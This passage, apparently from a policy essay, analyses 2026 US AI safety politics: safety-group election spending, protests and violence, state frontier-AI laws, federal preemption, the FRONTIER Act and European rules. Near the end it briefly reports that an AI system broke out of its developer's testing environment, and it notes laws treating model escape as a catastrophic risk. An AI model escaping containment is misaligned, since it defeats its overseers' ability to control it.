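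Such restrictions have a limited effect because money is interchangeable. Suppose a nonprofit has $40 million and plans to spend half on education and half on elections. If a donor gives it $20 million for education only, the nonprofit can use that gift for education and spend all of its own $40 million on elections. Its election spending rises by $20 million, although none of the donor's money pays for elections.

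Anthropic also seems to have given less than half of the total. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) dates that figure to June 30, when Anthropic had given $20 million. The July gift would have brought the total to at least $100 million and Anthropic's share to no more than 40 percent. These figures depend on the group's own count. The group does not have to name its other donors, which makes it harder to answer critics, who can assume that the rest of the money also comes from people with a stake in Anthropic.

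Anthropic's policy requests are one way to judge its motives. It wants governments to be able to fine AI developers and block dangerous models, including its own, which a company that cared only about profit would be unlikely to request. It also wants tighter controls on chip exports and on rivals who copy its models, which would help its business. A suspicious listener can therefore find evidence in these requests that Anthropic cares about more than profit, or that it is acting in its own interest.

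The money did not stop the Democrats Public First backed from winning. Some of their voters may not have known about it, since many of the ads were about other subjects. Republican candidates probably faced a greater risk from being associated with the money, because by September Trump's allies were openly attacking Anthropic. But Republicans without safety money also lost, so we can't tell from the elections how much the association hurt.

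### Three options for safety groups

Safety groups can court both parties, join the populists or stay out of elections.

The best argument for courting both parties is the number of Senate votes a federal safety law would need. Democrats held 47 seats before the election and gained at least seven, which would give them about 54. Most bills need 60 votes, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67, so a law that Trump opposed would need around 13 Republican senators. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Leading the Future also cites the need for 60 votes when it criticizes its opponents for partisanship. Newsweek's scores also suggest some common ground between Republican and Democratic lawmakers, who had similar averages on safety, regulation, jobs and national security.

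Some Republicans have taken political risks for AI safety. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill and then won a seat in the state Senate. The Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* describes a Public First Action project to support four members of Congress, including Senators Josh Hawley and Tom Cotton. If Republicans hear the safety argument from their own senators, they are less likely to treat it as a Democratic issue, as they came to treat climate change.

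Most of the Republicans Public First backed lost in November, and the money spent on them might have elected a Democrat instead. Backing Republicans also makes enemies among Democrats, who can fairly ask why a group that wants regulation is helping the party whose president opposes it.

Joining the populists would bring safety groups energy, allies in the unions and a public that already agrees with them about data centers. The strongest evidence for this strategy is how donors behaved. Brockman canceled a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff, and Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. If the aim is to frighten the industry out of elections, that aim was partly achieved before anyone voted. But the industry has not left. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it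 will be back in 2028.

Safety advocates who tie their cause to data centers would also tie it more closely to the Democrats. Thomas has described the aim of Guardrails Alliance as stopping an "autocratic takeover" by the Trump administration and the technology sector, and she urges Democrats to claim the issue "boldly." Republican voters who want AI under control are unlikely to feel welcome in that campaign. Data centers are also the one AI issue on which party clearly predicts where a member of Congress stands, so the safety cause would take on a party division it does not yet have. On Newsweek's scale from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster), Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97.

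The alliance with populists might also hurt safety groups. A campaign that discredits all AI money would discredit Anthropic's money and the groups that accept it. The allies also want different things, and a populist could be satisfied by cheaper electricity and a share of the profits, neither of which would reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

Staying out of elections would protect a group's reputation for independence, which matters because people trust independent experts more than companies or politicians on AI. ControlAI's success with British parliamentarians suggests that a group can do this without losing much influence. But candidates who fear a rich opponent may keep quiet about AI even after a good briefing. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor who gave to candidates in both parties, told Curi that he got involved for this reason, after watching crypto money shape what most candidates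 said about crypto in 2024.

Different organizations can take different options, and some already do, but the public may not tell them apart. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a related disagreement among safety advocates over whether to persuade developers to stop or to keep the most responsible ones ahead. A group that wants Anthropic to stop can hardly campaign on Anthropic's money, and populists have little reason to listen to a group that wants Anthropic to lead.

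### Protest, violence and the radical flank

Sociologists use the term "radical flank" for the part of a movement with more extreme tactics or demands than the rest. It might help moderates by making them look reasonable, or hurt them by making the whole movement look dangerous. Safety advocates have to consider both possibilities, because some opposition to AI turned violent in 2026.

In early April, someone fired shots at the Indianapolis home of Ron Gibson, a city councilor who had supported a data center, and left a note opposing data centers. A few days later, San Francisco police arrested a 20-year-old man whom they accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house and threatening OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was hurt in either attack. Prosecutors said the man in San Francisco had carried a document about AI and human extinction, so his attack, unlike the Indianapolis shooting,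 was linked to the safety position.

Peaceful protest was much more common. In March, about 200 people marched between the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, asking the companies to commit to a pause if their rivals did the same. Residents also protested against data centers across the country. Newsweek pictures one protest held in Kenilworth, New Jersey, two weeks before the election.

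In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) report two online experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and the other on climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, which was always described the same way, and a second group in the same movement. When the second group used radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence, participants saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect.

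*The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020), an earlier set of experiments, found that extreme protests, such as blocking highways or vandalizing property, reduced support for the movement that carried them out. Both findings can be true despite the apparent contradiction, because the experiments measured different things. A violent act can make people like a movement less and still make them prefer its moderate members to its radical ones. That preference is useful to a moderate organization looking for members, but support for the whole movement matters more to an advocate who needs a majority to back a law.

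Evidence from real protests is also mixed. Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed Britons before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil nonviolently blocked a motorway around London in 2022. People who became more aware of the group also became more supportive of the moderate group Friends of the Earth. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved between 1.5 and 7.9 percent of white voters toward the Republicans, while nonviolent protests in the same period had helped Democrats.

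The benefit that Simpson and colleagues found depends on people being able to tell the groups apart. Their participants could, because they were given a description of each, but few Americans could name two AI safety organizations, let alone say how they differ. Andreessen already lumps safety researchers together with anti-growth activists, and an attack by someone who had read about extinction risk makes it easier to do so. Violence could therefore hurt safety advocates more than it would hurt a well-known environmental charity.

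Opinion polls show no sign that the April attacks helped or hurt the wider cause. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed people before and after the attacks and found that opposition to nearby data centers had grown, while the share who expected AI to harm the country had barely changed. The shooting in Indianapolis evidently did not discredit the residents who were fighting data centers lawfully. But electricity bills and campaign ads influenced people much more than two local crimes did, and neither survey measured opinion of the organizations that warn about AI.

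## How the division affects AI regulation

The fourth premise of the squeeze claim also concerns law. If the split between enthusiasts and opponents hurts regulation, rules for frontier models, the most capable AI systems, should do worse than rules about things people can see, such as data centers, children's chatbots and deepfakes (realistic fake pictures or recordings of real people). Enthusiasts would oppose frontier rules because they slow progress, and skeptics, who think the danger is imaginary, would ignore them.

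### Votes on frontier models and on visible harms

Three states have passed frontier AI laws, all by large margins. California's SB 53, by the Democratic senator Scott Wiener, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar, and its sponsors, Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, are also Democrats (Wikipedia, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). Illinois went further with SB 315, which Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes as the first state law to require outside audits of large frontier developers.

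The table compares these laws with New York's bill to pause data center construction. The vote counts come from the California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025), AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, AnIntent's *Illinois SB 315 Requires Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI Labs* and Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*.

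| Measure | Vote | In favor (%) | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Senate 29–8 | 78 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Senate 58–1 | 98 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Senate 52–5, House 110–0 | 91 and 100 | Takes effect in January 2027, audits a year later |
| New York data center bill | Senate 44–16, Assembly 102–39 | 73 and 72 | Governor ordered a narrower pause in July 2026 |

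These totals are not broken down by party, but the number of seats each party held shows the minimum number of Republicans who voted yes. Democrats had 78 of the 118 seats in the Illinois House and 40 of the 59 in the Senate, so at least 32 House Republicans and 12 Republican senators must have voted for SB 315. By the same arithmetic, at least 17 of New York's 22 Republican senators voted for the RAISE amendments, but as few as 3 may have voted for the data center bill. California's 29–8 Senate vote may have split roughly along party lines, since the chamber had 30 Democrats and 10 Republicans.

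The New York comparison overstates Republican support for the RAISE Act, because the vote was on amendments that made an existing law milder, and Republicans who disliked the law had good reason to support them. The Illinois vote is better evidence because SB 315 added new duties. In these votes, rules for frontier AI were no more divisive than the measure with the most public anger behind it.

The data center bill had more effect on what companies could build. According to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026), it would have stopped new permits for a year for facilities drawing over 20 megawatts and added environmental reviews, new electricity rates and labor protections. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, instead issued an executive order on July 14. According to the law firm Linklaters, the order pauses state environmental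 permits for a year for data centers of 50 megawatts or more. Tom's Hardware's *New York enacts one-year data center ban* reported that she had signed the bill, but 6sqft's *New York imposes nation's first one-year ban on new large data centers* (2026) also describes an order that does less than the bill.

Hochul gave up little by issuing the order, because New York had almost no large data centers to protect, as Izaguirre (2026) points out in *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*. But developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers to the state's grid, equivalent to about 240 facilities of the smallest size the order covers. Many such projects are never built, so the order will probably delay far fewer.

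Elsewhere, anger about data centers has led to many more bills than bans. Legislators across the country have filed over 300 data center bills, and King, a reporter for the New York Public News Network, cites a count of at least a dozen states considering a moratorium. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt a project that local people wanted.

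Laws on other visible harms follow a similar pattern. In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, which makes companion chatbots identify themselves as AI and requires their operators to have a plan for users who talk about suicide. He vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept many such chatbots away from children, and SB 7, which would have required human oversight when employers use software to discipline or fire workers. Sexual deepfakes are the main exception. In 2025, Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including those made with AI, without the consent of the person shown. Only two House members voted against it. According to a legislative tracker by the law firm Steptoe (2026), the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act in January 2026, a bill that would let victims sue.

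Modest rules have therefore tended to pass and costly ones to fail, whether they concern models or visible harms. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared nine sets of rules in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found this pattern among frontier bills. The most demanding bill was California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and imposed duties on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power. None of the later state bills that CSIS examined included the shutdown requirement.

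### What became of the RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act is an example of how a rule for frontier AI gets milder. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with most of what safety advocates usually ask for, including outside audits and a ban on releasing models that were too dangerous. Technology companies objected. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the changes that followed to a conflict between industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger guardrails.

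Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity." She signed the amendments in March 2026. The next table, based on Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), compares the two versions.

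| Provision | Original | Amended |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | No ban |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes | No special protection |
| Highest fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes, following California's requirements |
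| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger |
| Reports to the state on risks from models used inside the company | None | Every three months |
| Regulator | Homeland security division | New office in the financial regulator, with power to write rules |

The industry got rid of the provisions that could have stopped a release or brought in outside inspectors. Safety advocates kept the disclosure rules and gained a few new provisions. The amended law counts a model escaping its developer's control as a catastrophic risk, and developers must pay fees that help fund the office overseeing them. That office can add reporting requirements, which California's regulator cannot do under SB 53.

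The lower fines matter more than they may seem to. Suppose a rule costs a company *c* dollars a year to obey, the fine for breaking it is *f*, and the chance of getting caught is *q*. A company that cared only about money would obey if

*q* × *f* > *c*.

If *c* is $5 million, a fine of $10 million is enough when the chance of getting caught is above 50 percent. A fine of $1 million or $3 million is never enough. Real companies also worry about lawsuits and bad publicity, so many would obey anyway, but the amended law relies on those worries much more than the original did.

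The amendments also changed the test for which companies have the heaviest duties, from spending on computing power to annual revenue above $500 million. This spares start-ups, which weakens the capture objection. But a laboratory that raised billions of dollars from investors and trained a very capable model would escape those duties if it sold almost nothing.

Ordinary bargaining explains most of this result. A Democratic governor negotiated the changes to the RAISE Act with a legislature that Democrats controlled, whereas one would expect Republicans or AI skeptics to have led the effort if party or camp politics had weakened the bill. The governor complained that the drafting was vague, and companies that would have to pay for compliance were pressing for changes. Legislators make similar deals about banks and medicines. California legislators added the same audit requirement to SB 53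 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote, although the Democrats in charge there did not need Republican votes.

Illinois lawmakers kept audits in their frontier AI bill when they voted in late May 2026, weeks after Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model because of its hacking ability. They could point to two states that already had frontier laws. They also made concessions. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that audits will not start until January 2028 and that fines are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. No one in the Illinois House voted against the bill, which suggests that skeptics were not dismissing frontier rules as science fiction.

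The split could still have hurt the RAISE Act indirectly. Hochul probably lost few votes by dropping the audits, because hardly anyone outside the industry and the safety groups was campaigning about them. Less than four months later, in an election year, she halted data centers, an issue that many voters cared about. This contrast fits the rival claim better than the squeeze claim. Most voters of both parties already supported safety rules, but too few were organized to punish a governor for weakening them.

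### Preemption

A state law survives only as long as Congress allows it to. President Trump's allies have tried repeatedly to override state AI laws:

- In 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year halt on state AI regulation into a budget bill. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it.
- In November 2025, Republican leaders tried again, as Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reports. An article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, describes these efforts as "repeatedly shot down."
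- In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones.
- In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override existing and future state rules.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 stayed in force, but federal pressure can discourage new state laws. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose bill the White House opposed, withdrew it earlier in 2026 and now plans to bring it back. The bill would require companies to publish safety plans, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems.

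The division over preemption does not follow party lines. Nearly every Republican senator rejected the ten-year halt in the 99–1 vote. At a Washington panel on December 1, 2026, Fiefia argued that states should keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, also quotes his objection to a three-year ban on state rules: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, replied that conflicting state rules cost small businesses most. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections.

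State laws against visible harms are easier to defend in this dispute. Trump's December order directed his advisers to ask Congress to override state AI laws, with exemptions for laws on child safety and data centers but not for those on frontier safety. The public would probably resist a law that stopped states from protecting children, and far fewer people would notice the loss of a state's incident reports.

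In June 2026, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a draft bill that would block certain state AI laws for three years in exchange for federal rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about advanced AI. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, who said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling." The Institute for Law & AI called it the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

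Seven weeks later, Trahan and Obernolte introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shows that it includes much of what New York had dropped:

- Large developers would need an independent audit every year.
- The very largest would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether they were controlling catastrophic risks.
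- The secretary of commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding.
- Breaking the audit and reporting rules would cost up to $1 million per violation per day, so a month's delay could cost $30 million, the same as the highest fine in the original RAISE Act.

In return, states could not impose their own rules on frontier transparency, audits or incident reporting, though they could still regulate how people use AI and protect minors. The revision won over several critics of the June draft, some of whom are quoted in *What They're Saying*, a selection of favorable comments from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bill. In it, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced," although he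 expects passing it to be "a pretty heavy lift." The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, also praises it. One group still wanted a guarantee that state laws would stay in force until the federal replacements were ready.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill was still in committee in September and remained a proposal in December. It will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it. Senate negotiators had a separate draft that, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), includes a duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models and an override of state laws. The House and Senate proposals both offer the industry a single national rule in return for stronger powers over models.

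Even the White House has accepted some limits on powerful AI. CSIS recounts that Anthropic's Mythos model led officials to consider a mandatory government review of the most capable models before release, but the order that followed in June set up only a voluntary review. That month the government also used export controls to bar non-US citizens from Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. These officials believed AI was powerful, and they acted because of a model's hacking ability, though mainly to protect national security.

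### Whether to rely on public anger

Safety advocates disagree about whether to use public anger about AI to help pass their laws. Those in favor argue that few voters demand rules about future disasters, while the companies that would have to obey them have money and a strong reason to lobby. People who are angry about electricity bills or layoffs can put the missing pressure on legislators. A legislator who has already defied the industry over data centers may also find it easier to defy it over audits, and a single bill could offer something to both safety advocates and people with these other complaints.

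Opponents of this strategy reply that legislators can satisfy angry voters with a construction ban and then consider AI dealt with, even though no model is safer. Supporters of the ban may lose interest once they have it. Anger at a president's allies also tends to become partisan, and a partisan bill is likely to fail in the Senate or be vetoed.

Frontier rules won more than three-quarters of the votes in every chamber in the table. These results do not support the strong version of the first argument, that such rules could never win votes on their own. But their costly provisions have lacked protection once companies objected. Hochul's decisions suggest that popular anger can provide that protection, since she removed a ban on releasing dangerous models and then imposed a ban on data center construction. The comparison is imperfect, because the construction ban cost existing New York businesses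 very little, and Maine's veto shows that popular anger can lose to local support for a single project.

The second argument is right that blunt measures don't regulate AI models, since Hochul's order applies only to buildings. But there is little sign that such measures reduce the political will to regulate frontier models. New York's legislature passed the RAISE amendments in March and the data center bill in June of the same session.

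Anger over AI had not made frontier rules partisan by the summer of 2026. Illinois passed SB 315 without a no vote in the House, even though opposition to data centers was growing that spring. That could change now that Democrats are about to control Congress. Sen. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, cited Jacob Coxon's warning about AI destroying humanity when he asked for a bipartisan Senate select committee (Office of Sen. Ruben Gallego, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). His proposal is bipartisan, but if the best-known politicians repeating such warnings are Democrats, Republicans may react as they did to Democratic leaders on climate change.

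Anger could also cause deadlock by making compromise harder. A federal law needs Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto, and Trump wants federal law to preempt state AI laws. Voters who are angry with AI companies would be unlikely to reward a Democrat for canceling their state's laws. Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) describes the party as torn between a populist message against the industry and a friendlier one, and the populist side would find it hardest to accept preemption in exchange for a federal law.

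Enthusiasts see an opportunity in the same situation. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that the threat of a veto should push Congress toward light rules. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) also thinks a federal standard is possible, but expects state laws to keep differing.

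AI incidents also create pressure for regulation, and this pressure does not depend on anger at data centers. When the FRONTIER Act appeared in July, its Republican co-sponsor Erin Houchin pointed out that an AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. She said in a press release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan that such incidents should not stay "behind closed doors." An escaped system is a direct reason to regulate models, and Houchin could cite it without criticizing her party's president. But advocates cannot plan on incidents, and one serious enough to settle the argument might cause irreversible harm.

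On this evidence, public anger is most useful to safety advocates when they can direct it at a particular decision, such as a governor's plan to remove audits. It is a poor substitute for a frontier bill, and it may make it harder to reach the deal with Republicans that a federal law requires.

### Europe and the Paris Call

If divisions between camps or parties were the main obstacle to frontier AI rules in the United States, places where parties fight less about AI should have stronger rules. The European Union has broader ones. Its AI Act puts the heaviest duties on models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the 10²⁶ threshold in the American state laws. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that three models exceeded the American threshold and about fifteen more exceeded only the European one, though developers often keep their training compute secret. In Europe, an incident can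 also count as serious if it kills one person or violates fundamental rights, while the American laws define a catastrophe as harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage.

European rules nevertheless met resistance similar to that in New York. CSIS reports that the governments of EU member states were reluctant to regulate frontier developers from the start, and that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, calls for outside evaluations, but developers can skip them if their model resembles one already considered safe or if they cannot find qualified experts. Companies complained that the requirement went beyond the Act, while Yoshua Bengio, who led part of the drafting, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework."

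In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. For AI inside products such as medical devices, the delay could last until August 2028. The Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. It left in place the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. The proposal therefore postponed rules about uses that affect people directly but kept the rules about powerful models, the opposite of what the squeeze claim would predict.

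International agreements have been weaker still. In November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, an article in The Next Web, reports that the Call promises shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate." The Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

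American politics may explain why the US stayed out, but not why the countries that signed agreed to so little. A government that strictly limits its own companies risks losing business to countries with no limits. That concern is also behind the American argument about China. It would remain even if enthusiasts and opponents stopped quarreling, and removing it would take an agreement that the largest AI powers were willing to join.
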